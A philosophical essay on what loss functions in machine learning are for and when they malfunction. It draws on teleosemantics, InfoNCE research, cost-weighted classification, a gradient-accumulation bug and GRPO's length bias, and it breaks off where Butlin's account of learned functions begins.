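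Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *for* a property from selection *of* the things that have it. Suppose a toy sorts balls by letting them fall through small holes, and all the small balls happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. This distinction doesn't settle whether the frog's cells have the function of detecting small, dark, moving things or detecting food, because both properties played a causal role. The cells fired because the flies were small, dark and moving, and firing helped the frog because the flies were food.

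Ruth Millikan argues that what a signal represents depends on its consumer, meaning whatever uses the signal. *Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that respond to a leopard alarm by running into trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up and to a snake alarm by looking down. Each call represents the situation in which the listeners' response would help them survive. By the same reasoning, the frog's signal is about food, because snapping and swallowing help the frog only if it catches food.

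Karen Neander looks instead at what the detector itself contributes. It helps feed the frog by responding to small dark moving things, and it can't respond to nutrition as such. On her view, its function is therefore to respond to those things, and whether the frog gets a meal depends on other parts of the frog and on the pond.

The logistic loss has a similar history. People kept it in settings where the model that minimized it also minimized the error rate, and where it trained well. In a training run, the update rule is the consumer of the slopes. Its steps have been useful only when they led to better filters, so Millikan's approach suggests that the slopes are supposed to point towards fewer mistakes. An engineer who compares finished filters by their loss is another consumer, and her comparisons succeed only if the loss ranks the filters correctly. If people copied the loss partly because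 such comparisons worked often enough, it could also have the function of ranking filters, though it would perform that function less reliably.

On Neander's approach, the loss has a more modest function. The loss code receives scores and labels, and has no access to mistakes on future emails. It contributes by supplying slopes that push each score towards its label. If the filter turns out badly because someone mislabelled the training emails, the loss has still performed its function, just as the frog's detector did when it responded to the pellet.

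One way to make progress is to look for the machine-learning counterpart of the pellet, a case in which tracking and trainability separate.

### InfoNCE and mutual information

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE, a loss for learning from unlabelled data. In the paper's speech experiments, a network turned each moment of a recording into a list of numbers, its representation. Given a summary of the recording so far, the model had to pick which of $N$ candidates came a fraction of a second later. InfoNCE is the cross-entropy for that choice. The aim was to get representations useful for other tasks, such as recognizing speech sounds.

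Their rationale was mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Two records of the same fair coin toss share one bit, and two separate tosses share none. For a summary $c$ and a later moment $x$, the mutual information is

$$I(x;c) = \sum_{x,c} p(x,c)\,\log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}.$$

They reasoned that representations with high mutual information would keep what different parts of a recording have in common, such as the sound being spoken, and drop local noise. They also showed that

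$$I(x;c) \ge \log N - L,$$

where $L$ is the InfoNCE loss. With 8 candidates and a loss of 1 bit, for example, the mutual information is at least 2 bits. So InfoNCE bounds mutual information, which was itself a stand-in for usefulness.

A simple classifier recognized 64.6% of speech sounds from the representations, compared with 39.7% from standard hand-designed audio features. A network trained on labels throughout recognized 74.6%.

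The bound can never exceed $\log N$, and *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) says the mutual information in natural images is likely higher than that. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) found that the existing lower bounds all become either badly biased or highly variable when mutual information is large.

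If InfoNCE works because it tracks mutual information, better tracking should give better representations. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained networks to relate the top half of each digit to the bottom half and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the representation of the top half.

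One experiment used networks that can always be run backwards to recover the image. These networks lose no information, so the true mutual information between the two halves is the same for every setting of the parameters, and an exact measure of it would have had zero slope. Yet training on InfoNCE raised both InfoNCE's estimate of the mutual information and the classifier's accuracy. When a reversible network was instead trained to make the classifier's job as hard as possible, the classifier did worse than it did on raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum.

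Another experiment varied the critic, the part of the model that scores how well two representations match. A more flexible critic allows a tighter bound. With InfoNCE, every critic came close to the highest value the bound can reach, but on another common bound the most flexible critic was clearly the tightest. Under either bound, representations trained with the most flexible critic barely beat raw pixels, while those trained with simpler critics did clearly better.

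These are small experiments on easy images, but van den Oord and colleagues' results contain a similar case. When they took the wrong candidates from the same speaker as the right one, accuracy on speech sounds rose from 64.6% to 65.5%. Tschannen and colleagues point out that this breaks the independence the bound requires, without which the InfoNCE estimate can exceed the true mutual information. So a change that removed the guarantee that the loss tracks its target slightly improved the representations.

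In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) studied a widely used form of InfoNCE in which every representation has the same length, so we can picture representations as points on a sphere. They proved that, as the number of wrong candidates grows, the loss comes to favour alignment, where matching items, such as two crops of the same photograph, lie close together, and uniformity, where the points spread evenly over the sphere.

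They then trained networks on direct measures of these two properties, without the contrastive loss. The table gives the accuracy of the best network of each kind.

| Task | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs, STL-10 | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| Labelling photographs, ImageNet-100 | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| Judging film reviews | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Judging product reviews | 83.86% | 80.95% |

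When Wang and Isola took a poorly trained photograph network and trained it further on only one of the two properties, it got worse, but training it on both improved it. This is good evidence that the properties matter for images. The results on reviews suggest that the properties aren't the whole explanation, at least for text. Wang and Isola also connect uniformity with preserving information, so information still plays some part in their explanation.

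Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested this most directly by repairing InfoNCE. They showed that InfoNCE falls short of the true mutual information for any finite number of candidates. If the true value is 2 bits, it can reach at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 with 64. Their repair adds another possible answer, that none of the candidates is the real match. On data with known mutual information, the repaired loss gave the most accurate estimates of the methods they compared. But when they used it to train a network on small photographs, the resulting representations gave 65.74% accuracy, compared with 65.98% for ordinary InfoNCE.

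The same experiment showed that losses with the same ideal solution can differ in how well they train. Ryu and colleagues proved that all the losses in one family share an ideal solution. On a task with 100 possible answers, a model trained with one of these losses reached 65.59% accuracy, while a model trained with another, based on the spherical score, reached 4.33%. They think the shape of the spherical loss makes it hard to minimize by gradient descent.

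### Is estimating mutual information a phantom function?

Measuring mutual information exactly would be a phantom function for InfoNCE, like warding off the evil eye, since no finite number of candidates eliminates the gap between its estimate and the true value. But InfoNCE does bound mutual information from below when the candidates are independent, so that function is real. With 64 candidates and a true value of 2 bits, the bound can come within 0.07 bits. InfoNCE is therefore still useful as a measure that reads low, though it is unsuitable when the mutual information is large.

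A better candidate for a phantom function is improving representations *by* raising mutual information. InfoNCE does improve representations, but the reversible networks improved while the mutual information stayed fixed. Improving representations therefore seems to be a real function of InfoNCE, and the original explanation of how it does so seems mostly wrong.

Some researchers use InfoNCE to measure mutual information rather than to train representations. For them, its function is measurement, so the gap between its estimate and the true mutual information is a defect. A speech researcher who uses InfoNCE only for training and never looks at the estimate has no reason to mind the gap.

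### A loss that matches the costs but trains worse

InfoNCE's official target may simply have been a bad choice. The tracking view would have more trouble with a case where the target is right, the loss matches it, and training on another loss still gives better results. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case.

Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. One can build this into training by multiplying the cross-entropy on pneumonia X-rays by 99. Alternatively, one can train on ordinary cross-entropy and apply the costs afterwards. If the trained model gives diagnosis $y$ a probability $q_y$, and $w_y$ is the weight on that diagnosis, the adjusted value is

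$$\frac{w_y q_y}{\sum_k w_k q_k}.$$

With two diagnoses, a 5% chance of pneumonia becomes about 84%. The adjusted model answers "pneumonia" whenever the original probability is above 1%.

If training always found the best possible model, the choice between the two methods would make no difference. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities, and the adjustment formula turns those into exactly the outputs that minimize the weighted loss.

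Autor and colleagues compared the methods on 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single label, using 70% for training and 20% for testing. The model was a 121-layer network already trained to recognize everyday photographs. They also trained an image model with 86 million parameters on two standard sets of small photographs, putting the extra weight on the hardest category in each. They scaled the weights so that a model that used only the category frequencies would start with the same loss under both methods. They measured both methods by the *weighted* loss on test images, which should favour weighted training. The table averages the best point from each of five runs.

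| Category with extra weight | Weighted training | Costs applied afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Applying the weights after training did better than weighted training in every comparison, and on every task except infiltration its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The gains in decisions were smaller. On a score that counts right answers with the same weights, pneumonia improved from 0.292 to 0.309, while enlarged heart and infiltration did not change. The adjustment was necessary, because without it the unweighted model did worse than weighted training on the pneumonia task.

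Their explanation is that a classifier has to both learn how likely each diagnosis is and choose an answer given those probabilities. They describe the loss as giving the machine incentives for both, but say this is only an "as if" description. In gradient descent, weighting changes which discoveries lower the loss, and by how much.

For example, suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of pneumonia, and could learn to split them into equal groups with chances of 10% and 50%. The split lowers ordinary cross-entropy by 0.102. With a ratio of 99 to 1 and weights that average one, it lowers the weighted loss by only 0.008, because the model should answer "pneumonia" for all these patients either way. Near the 1% threshold, splitting a group at 1% into groups at 0.2% and 1.8% lowers both losses by about 0.004.

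So the weighted loss is insensitive mainly to distinctions that don't affect the decision, which someone who thinks a surrogate should track the costs might consider a virtue. But the features that distinguish a 10% patient from a 50% patient, such as a faint patch on the X-ray, may also help with patients near the threshold, and a network has to learn them somehow. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted training might do better where the early learning is very easy.

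The experiments support the result more strongly than the explanation for it. Only 0.3% of the training images, about 200, show pneumonia, and weighted training gives them nearly a quarter of the total weight. The network could therefore be fitting the peculiarities of a few X-rays. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the cat experiment had as many cats as any other category and showed a larger relative gap.

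For the hospital's mole classifier, which has a weight of 20, the results suggest training on ordinary cross-entropy and flagging any mole with a melanoma probability above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The threshold would then account for the weight, so the loss would no longer need to, provided that it led to good probabilities.

### Artiga's dual-aspect theory

A theory that looks only at intentions will tend to take InfoNCE's mutual-information rationale at face value, and one that looks only at copying will tend to ignore it. Artiga's dual-aspect theory combines the two. On this theory, an effect is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if and only if

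- people have reproduced things of that type partly because they had the effect, and
- someone with control over the thing designs, produces or intends to use it for that effect.

Meeting one condition is enough for a function, but only a marginal one. Driving nails is a paradigm function of hammers because it meets both. Amulets have marginal functions because they meet only the second condition, and totem poles because they meet only the first. A rock that happens to block the wind meets neither condition, so blocking the wind isn't its function.

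The theory sorts the effects of losses fairly naturally:

| Effect | Copied because of it? | Intended? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy leads training to accurate classifiers | Yes | Yes | Paradigm |
| InfoNCE leads training to useful representations | Yes | Yes | Paradigm |
| InfoNCE measures mutual information exactly | No | By some users, perhaps | Marginal at most |
| InfoNCE spreads representations evenly, before anyone noticed | Probably | No | Marginal |
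| The logistic loss ranks every pair of models correctly | No | By some beginners, perhaps | Marginal at most |

One could object that this is two theories joined by "or". Artiga replies that a concept can have several dimensions without having several meanings. Flying, laying eggs and having feathers all make something a more typical bird, but a penguin is still a bird in the same sense as a robin. The reply seems fair, but it means accepting that even the constant 7 can be for reducing mistakes, since an intention is enough for a marginal function. Artiga would also require some support for the effect, if anyone insists on it, but thinks people rarely intend anything so unreasonable.

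The theory also gives no basis for choosing between tracking and trainability as the function of an ordinary surrogate. People choose and copy the logistic loss both because it has usable slopes everywhere and because its minimum is in the right place, so both effects look like paradigm functions.

Artiga offers a further test, based on the claim that marginal functions explain little about an object's structure. We learn hardly anything about an amulet's shape from knowing that it is for warding off the evil eye. If the logistic loss were for ranking models as the error rate does, we would expect it to have a step at zero like the error rate, and it doesn't. It is steep for badly wrong answers because it has to supply slopes. It slopes downwards at a margin of zero, as consistency requires, because it has to share its best model with the error rate. Each function therefore explains only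 part of the formula.

### Is making training work only a means?

A defender of tracking could reply that the engineer cares about slopes and training only because they help her get few mistakes. On this view, the surrogate's purpose is to serve the target, and making training work is only the means.

The premise is true, but a means can still be a function. Pumping blood is a means to delivering oxygen, which is a means to staying alive, and pumping is still the heart's function. By the same reasoning, tracking is also a means, since the engineer doesn't want her loss to agree with the error rate for its own sake and would give up that agreement for a better filter. In Autor and colleagues' experiments, the loss that ignored the costs gave better results. The reply therefore supports the view that a surrogate's function is to serve the target, but leaves open whether it should do so by tracking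 it.

Some tracking seems necessary. If an engineer shuffled all the labels, the loss would be just as smooth, but the classifier would be useless. Ordinary cross-entropy worked for the hospital only because its best model, after adjustment, was also the best by the hospital's costs. Of the three kinds of tracking, sharing a best model is the hardest to do without, though the two losses may only need to share it approximately and after some conversion.

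In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), Paul de Font-Reaulx describes a similar split in theories of human and animal motivation. He observes that people expect reward both to provide simple signals for learning and to be what an agent ultimately tries to achieve, and argues that in natural agents different things play these two roles. A reward signal is evidence about value, much as a retinal signal is evidence about distance, and neither signal is the thing it helps us estimate. He notes that learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when sweetness guides someone who aims to eat healthily.

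He is writing about minds, but the comparison with losses is useful. A loss's slope can help move parameters towards a low error rate even if the loss doesn't measure the error rate, as long as the slope's errors don't all push the parameters in the same direction.

### A verdict for each theory

The system theory comes closest to saying that a surrogate's function is to make training work, because the loss affects the model only through its slopes. In the hospital's revised procedure, the final adjustment, not the loss, has the function of accounting for the costs.

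On the simple intentional theory, the answer depends on who is using the formula. Van den Oord and colleagues wanted InfoNCE to preserve mutual information, so that was a function of their loss. Someone who reads Wang and Isola and uses the same formula to spread out representations gives it a different function. Under the ICE theory, an engineer who knows the later experiments can still say that InfoNCE is for producing useful representations, but can no longer justify saying that it does so by maximizing mutual information.

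An etiological theorist can say that people usually kept copying a surrogate because training on it led to good models. For the logistic loss, part of the explanation is that it shares a best model with the target. For InfoNCE, bounding mutual information seems to be no part of the explanation, although a mistaken belief about the bound may have encouraged some of the copying. Followers of Millikan and Neander would still disagree about whether to describe the function as reducing mistakes or as supplying the slopes that help reduce them. They would therefore disagree about whether a surrogate performs its function in a run with bad labels, where the slopes are correct but the number of mistakes doesn't fall.

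On Artiga's theory, the paradigm function of a surrogate is to lead training to good models. Providing usable slopes and sharing a best model with the target are further functions that contribute to it. This verdict seems the most plausible because it fits both the reasons people give for choosing losses and the experiments in which surrogates succeed at either tracking the target or making training work, but not both. On this view, a surrogate can misrank any number of models, as the logistic loss did with A and B, and still perform its main function.

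## When does a loss malfunction?

If the main function of a surrogate is to lead training to good models, a bad model is a reason to suspect the loss, but not proof that it malfunctioned, because mislabeled data or too small a network can also make a run fail. We need a way to distinguish failures of the loss from failures with other causes.

Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, defines a malfunction as an artifact's failure to perform its intended function, provided that

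- performing that function is physically possible,
- a competent operator is trying to use the artifact for it, and
- she is using it under conditions that its designers designed it for.

Baker accepts that an amulet can be for harming its owner's enemies, but she doesn't count its failure to harm them as a malfunction, because no amulet can harm anyone's enemies. InfoNCE also can't measure mutual information exactly with a finite number of candidates, so on her definition its failure to do so isn't a malfunction, even for someone who wanted an exact measure. In *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, Toyoshima and Jansen cite the philosopher Roberts, who treats such cases as severe malfunctions.

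Baker's requirement of physical possibility presumably means that an artifact could perform its function in suitable circumstances. The logistic loss meets this requirement, because it could lead training to a filter that makes few mistakes. If the artifact had to be able to perform its function in the same run in which it failed, no loss could ever malfunction, because code for the logistic loss always returns the same number for the same scores and labels and so couldn't have done anything different in that run.

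Baker's example of an incompetent operator is a two-year-old at a computer. The hospital engineer who typed a weight of 0.2 instead of 20 is a harder case. If she wrote the weight into her own loss, she designed a defective loss, and Baker lists defective design, as in the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, among the sources of malfunction. But if the weight is a setting in someone else's library, the engineer is an operator who made a mistake, and the loss didn't malfunction. The resulting classifier is the same either way. Convention often determines where a software artifact ends and its use begins.

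A car that is out of gas hasn't malfunctioned, because nobody designed it to run without gas. Likewise, a loss hasn't malfunctioned if training fails because someone shuffled the labels. It is less clear whether the naive code malfunctions when it returns infinity at a margin of −1,000, since its programmer probably never thought about such margins. Baker describes a device that explodes after a few seconds because its designer overlooked the pressure of a gas, and she treats this as a flaw in the design. By that reasoning, the programmer's failure to consider such margins doesn't excuse the code's behavior.

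### Is a broken loss still a loss?

Bjørn Jespersen and Massimiliano Carrara distinguish two readings of a phrase like "malfunctioning corkscrew". On the subsective reading, a malfunctioning corkscrew is still a corkscrew. On the privative reading, it isn't one, much as a fake banknote isn't a banknote. They hold that on either reading it cannot work as a corkscrew.

Toyoshima and Jansen think the choice depends at least partly on how we define the kind. Whether a smartphone that can't make calls is still a smartphone depends on whether smartphones have to be telephones. Suppose a programmer leaves out a minus sign in her code for cross-entropy. Her code isn't cross-entropy if cross-entropy is whatever computes a certain formula, but it still supplies a loss if a loss is whatever quantity a training run reduces. The run will reduce that quantity efficiently while making the model worse.

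In earlier work, Jansen also distinguished having a malfunction from malfunctioning. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction while it sits in the garage, but it is malfunctioning only when someone tries to start it. Baker's definition covers only malfunctioning, since it requires an operator who is trying to use the artifact. Software can have a malfunction for years before anyone runs it on data that reveal the problem.

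### Can software wear out?

A screwdriver's tip wears down until it slips out of the screw. The design is still good and other screwdrivers of the same model still work, so the fault lies in this one screwdriver. In 2015 the philosophers Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero argued that software cannot fail this way.

Floridi and his colleagues distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artifact *dysfunctions* if it sometimes or always fails to do what it is supposed to do, like a worn screwdriver. It *misfunctions* if it at least sometimes has unintended and undesirable effects, even though it may do what it is supposed to do. Intact copies of a program have the same instructions, so if one copy fails, either the hardware is at fault or the programmers made a mistake that is in every copy. They conclude that software can misfunction in a limited sense but can't dysfunction.

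The argument seems right about formulas, which can't wear out. The remaining ways to fail are to write code that doesn't compute the formula or to use the formula for a job it doesn't suit.

It is more doubtful for code. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) find that the argument assumes software is a self-contained unit and gives the engineer complete control over what the machine does. They reject both assumptions. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and programs take part in creating and running it. As a result, its performance can vary, often for the worse, even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error. Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a short summary of their paper, adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it.

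A loss can therefore be at fault in at least four ways, and the theories of function treat them differently.

| Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Coding fault | The code doesn't compute what its specification requires. |
| Design flaw | The code matches the formula, but the formula has a bad effect on training. |
| Misuse | Someone takes a loss that suits one setting and uses it in another. |
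| Bad target | The loss serves its target, but the target doesn't serve the people who chose it. |

### An average of averages

A coding fault of this kind affected much of the training of language models until late 2024. These models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the loss is usually the average cross-entropy over all the tokens in a batch of texts. When a batch is too large for memory, engineers use gradient accumulation. The program splits the batch into mini-batches, calculates a gradient for each, and adds them up before changing the parameters. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

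Suppose two mini-batches have total losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ and contain $m_1$ and $m_2$ tokens. The correct average is on the left, and the one that widely used libraries computed is on the right:

$$\frac{L_1+L_2}{m_1+m_2} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{L_1}{m_1}+\frac{L_2}{m_2}\right)$$

The average of the mini-batches' average losses equals the average loss over all tokens if the mini-batches have the same number of tokens. But suppose one mini-batch has a text of 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and the other has a text of 90 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct loss, averaged over all 100 tokens, is 2.1, but the average of the two averages is 2.5. Using the average of the averages gives a token in the short text nine times as much influence on the parameters as a token in the long one.

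In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael (2024) announced a fix in their training library, Unsloth. They credit one researcher with discovering the problem in 2021 and another with rediscovering it a few days before their post. It may have lasted so long partly because its effect on the loss can be tiny. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, someone training an image captioner on 64 examples at a time got a first loss of 4.0953 with mini-batches of 16 and 4.0978 with mini-batches of 4.

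A popular explanation was rounding error, but researchers had found the same gap when they accumulated gradients at higher precision. Daniel and Michael removed the division by the number of tokens, and the loss curves for every way of splitting the batch then coincided, so the division was to blame. They also trained a small set of added parameters both ways and measured how far the results were from those of full-batch training. Rounding alone accounted for a distance of 0.0068, while the faulty averaging gave distances from 0.0196 to 0.0286, growing with the number of mini-batches. (These distances don't tell us whether the models were any worse to use.)

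The proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one is less convincing, because it assumes that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can also be lower. If the short text in the example has an average loss of 2 and the long one 3, the correct loss is 2.9 and the faulty one is still 2.5.

The fix is to count the tokens in all the mini-batches first and divide by that total. Daniel and Michael worked with Hugging Face to add it to Hugging Face's library too. According to the library's current documentation, *Gradient accumulation*, a custom loss function must accept this count as an input and divide by it. Otherwise the program still divides by the number of mini-batches, and the fault can remain.

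Commenters disagreed about whether the old behaviour was a fault. In the Hacker News discussion of *Bugs in LLM Training*, one called it "a feature, not a bug", because it gives every example equal weight, while the fix gives every token equal weight. Another replied that this isn't really a choice, since only the fixed version maximizes the probability of the data. The averaging was also deliberate. In an earlier forum thread, *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, someone asked whether the library should add gradients instead of averaging them, and the reply defended averaging as the natural extension of a loss that is itself an average over samples.

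Giving every text equal weight can be sensible. Fireworks AI, which offers training as a service, recommends dividing the loss by the number of tokens for ordinary fine-tuning but by the number of texts for DPO. The old code, however, gave texts equal weight only if each mini-batch held a single text. With four texts in each, a text's influence depended on which others shared its mini-batch, and an engineer who bought more memory to fit larger mini-batches would have unknowingly changed how much each text counted. It is hard to believe that anyone intended a text's influence to depend on these things.

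The code was intended to reproduce full-batch training and failed to. The fix shows that it could have done so, and competent engineers encountered the fault in ordinary use, so the failure was a malfunction by Baker's definition. In Jansen's terms, the code had a malfunction all along but was malfunctioning only when someone ran it on mini-batches with different numbers of tokens.

An etiological theorist can agree, on the plausible assumption that engineers copied the practice because it worked for images. When each image has one label, averaging equal-sized mini-batches gives exactly the full-batch result. The function of the practice would then be to reproduce full-batch training, and the copies used for text failed to do that. On Cummins's version of the system theory, the code never had that function for texts of unequal length, because it couldn't perform it. Conley's amendment lets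 us call the code dysfunctional, since it needed equal token counts and the corrected code doesn't.

Floridi and his colleagues would call the fault a design error, because every copy had it. But it is hard to say whose error it was. Averaging over the tokens in a batch is correct when the batch is complete, and averaging over mini-batches is correct when their token counts are equal, but combining the two caused the fault. According to another Hacker News comment, the library keeps a separate copy of its code for each kind of model, so each had to be fixed separately. This supports de Haas and Houkes, because there was no self-contained unit that one engineer controlled.

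### A loss that favours long wrong answers

The second kind of fault is in the formula itself. To train a language model to solve mathematical problems, engineers have it write several answers to the same problem and check them with a program. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. One method for doing this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became well known through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length. GRPO uses less compute than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method it is based on.

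If answer $i$ has $n_i$ tokens and receives a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0, GRPO pushes the probability of each of its tokens up or down in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\cdot\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over all the answers to that question. Suppose one answer in eight is right. The second factor is then 2.65 for the right answer and −0.38 for each wrong one. In a wrong answer of 100 tokens, each token gets a push of −0.0038, but in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens it gets only −0.00038. Among wrong answers, training therefore favours the long ones. Among right answers it favours the short ones, because their tokens get a larger push upwards.

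Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and a second one, in which dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. The standard deviation is 0.33 when one answer in eight is right and 0.5 when four are, so the same difference from the mean counts about 1.5 times as much on the harder question.

Liu and colleagues started from the target, the average reward, and derived what the formula should have been. The slope of the average reward is the average of each answer's reward times the slope of the logarithm of its probability. That logarithm is a sum over the answer's tokens, so the reward weights every token equally, however long the answer is. Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average slope, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the answer. The group's mean depends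 slightly on the answer, which belongs to the group, but Liu and colleagues show that this only multiplies the average slope by a constant. The derivation never divides by the length or the standard deviation, so their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), removes both divisions.

When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using each version, its answers grew longer as its rewards rose. With GRPO, the answers kept getting longer after the rise in rewards had slowed, while with Dr. GRPO their length levelled off. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on five mathematical tests substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. A larger model trained with the corrected loss got 43.3% on AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students, and averaged 51.4% over the five tests, compared with 38.2% before training. Good results therefore don't require the two divisions, but we can't tell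 how much the correction contributed because there was no matching run with GRPO.

It is uncertain how much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's long-windedness comes from the bias. Liu and colleagues report that during reinforcement learning its right answers grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and its wrong answers from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. A bias that lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones should have made the wrong ones grow faster. Perhaps the habit of writing at length spread from wrong answers to right ones, or perhaps most of the growth had another cause, such as longer reasoning being useful. The figures also exclude answers that reached the length limit, which could hide some of the difference.

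The bias also complicates research that compares training only on right answers with training only on wrong ones. The first pushes a model's answers to become shorter and the second pushes them to become longer, so the comparison may partly measure the effect of length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated such a comparison with the corrected loss and found the same trends.

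Under Baker's definition, GRPO didn't malfunction. Its intended function was to make models better at earning rewards, and it did. Long wrong answers are an unwanted side effect, which Floridi and his colleagues call a misfunction. Toyoshima and Jansen follow Artiga's looser characterization, that an artifact malfunctions if it doesn't perform its function in the way it is supposed to. That could cover GRPO, if a loss for earning rewards is also supposed to treat wrong answers alike.

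Researchers often took longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason, and several groups tried to reproduce the effect. On an etiological theory, if people copied GRPO partly because it made answers longer, then lengthening answers is one of its functions, and the bias helps it perform that function. A defender of the theory could reply that people copied GRPO because they believed long answers showed better reasoning. That belief was at best partly true. In nearly half of the cases that Liu and colleagues examined, answers in which R1-Zero reflected on its own work were no more accurate than answers in which it didn't. On the system theory, the division by length contributes to the model's tendency to write long wrong answers, and this doesn't count as a malfunction.

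Liu and colleagues also examined five popular open-source programs for PPO. All five divided the loss by the length of the answer, although the published formula for PPO doesn't. The same division is therefore a coding fault in those programs and a design flaw in GRPO. We can't tell which it is from the code alone, because that depends on which formula the programmer had accepted as the standard.

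### The right loss in the wrong place

Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. In pretraining, a program packs texts into blocks of a fixed length, so dividing by the length only multiplies the loss by a constant and makes the arithmetic more stable. But when answers vary in length, the division changes which answers count most.

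This history is a guess, but there is a documented case of a loss used outside its intended conditions. Training with DiscoPOP, the loss that GPT-4 proposed, had trouble converging when its discoverers scaled the margin very differently than in their search.

Under Baker's definition, neither case is a malfunction if we judge the loss by its original designers' plans, because they didn't design it for those conditions. An etiological theorist can say much the same about DiscoPOP, since its history of selection doesn't include those scales. But the programmers who put the pretraining code into a PPO library were designers too. They intended it for answers of varying length, so the averaging malfunctioned if we judge it by their intention.

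Toyoshima and Jansen would allow a malfunction even without a new designer. They use the term "usefact" for a thing that someone intends to use for a purpose other than the one its makers had, if it had any makers. For example, if someone uses a pebble as a paperweight and a strong gust blows the papers away, they count the pebble as malfunctioning because it failed at what its user intended. Applied to losses, this view would count almost any disappointing experiment as a malfunction.

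### A good loss for a bad target

A loss can also achieve exactly the goal its designers set and still lead to useless models, because the goal was wrong. Mutual information, which van den Oord and colleagues hoped to preserve with InfoNCE, is an example of such a goal. In one of Tschannen and colleagues' experiments, the loss that bounded mutual information most tightly gave representations that barely beat raw pixels.

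On the simple intentional theory, whether the loss malfunctioned depends on which intention we consider. It succeeded if its function was to bound mutual information, but failed if its function was to produce useful representations. Baker's definition gives the same result, because both functions can be performed and the experimenters were competent. De Haas would probably choose the wider intention, which was to produce useful representations. His 2026 paper on software functions and designers' intentions, listed on PhilPeople, holds that an object's function should reflect the effect its designer meant it to have on its surroundings. For a loss, the relevant surroundings are the model, not a theoretical quantity that nobody uses.

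An etiological theorist has a firmer reason to call this a malfunction. Researchers kept copying losses of this family because they led to useful representations, so a version that doesn't lead to them fails to do what explains why it exists, however well it fits the original rationale. On the system theory, however, nothing inside the training system malfunctioned, because the loss supplied gradients and the network changed in response.

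### Is model B's low loss a malfunction?

Model B has a lower logistic loss than A, although B makes a mistake and A makes none. The code correctly computes B's loss as 0.371, and the target is reasonable, at least for an engineer who wants few mistakes. B's loss is low because the formula gives a lower loss to confident right answers, which follows from the gradual slope that makes the loss trainable.

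An engineer might nevertheless intend the loss to rank every pair of models as the error rate does. Its ranking of A and B would still not be a malfunction under Baker's definition, because no setting of the logistic loss can rank all pairs correctly. If the engineer has two finished filters and keeps B because its loss is lower, the mistake is hers, because she could have counted the errors and instead relied on the loss far from its minimum, where the bound that Zhong quotes doesn't help.

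The verdict is nearly the same on the etiological theory. If people copied the logistic loss partly because its rankings were right often enough, then ranking models is one of its functions, and it failed to perform that function here. But one failure doesn't make the loss defective, just as a sperm in Millikan's example isn't defective merely because it fails to fertilize an egg. An engineer's wish for a perfect ranking makes B's low loss a malfunction only on the simple intentional theory, without Baker's conditions.

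A small change to the code would cause a real malfunction. If the code skipped every case with a negative margin, B's mean loss would be 0.026, and its one mistake would add nothing to the gradient, so further training would not directly correct it. This is a malfunction by Baker's definition, but an engineer who looked only at the loss would think B was doing better than ever.

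## What function does a trained model get from its loss?

The gradient of the loss shapes a model's parameters, so a bug that hides some of the model's mistakes from the gradient affects the model as well as the reported loss. A trained spam filter may therefore get functions from its training, much as a heart gets a function from evolution. Those functions might concern the surrogate, which guided the training, or the target, which the engineer cared about.

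### Functions from feedback

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that learning can create functions just as natural selection can. Natural selection spreads traits that help organisms reproduce, and training similarly preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. Butlin lists five elements that the two processes share, which we can apply to the spam filter as follows.

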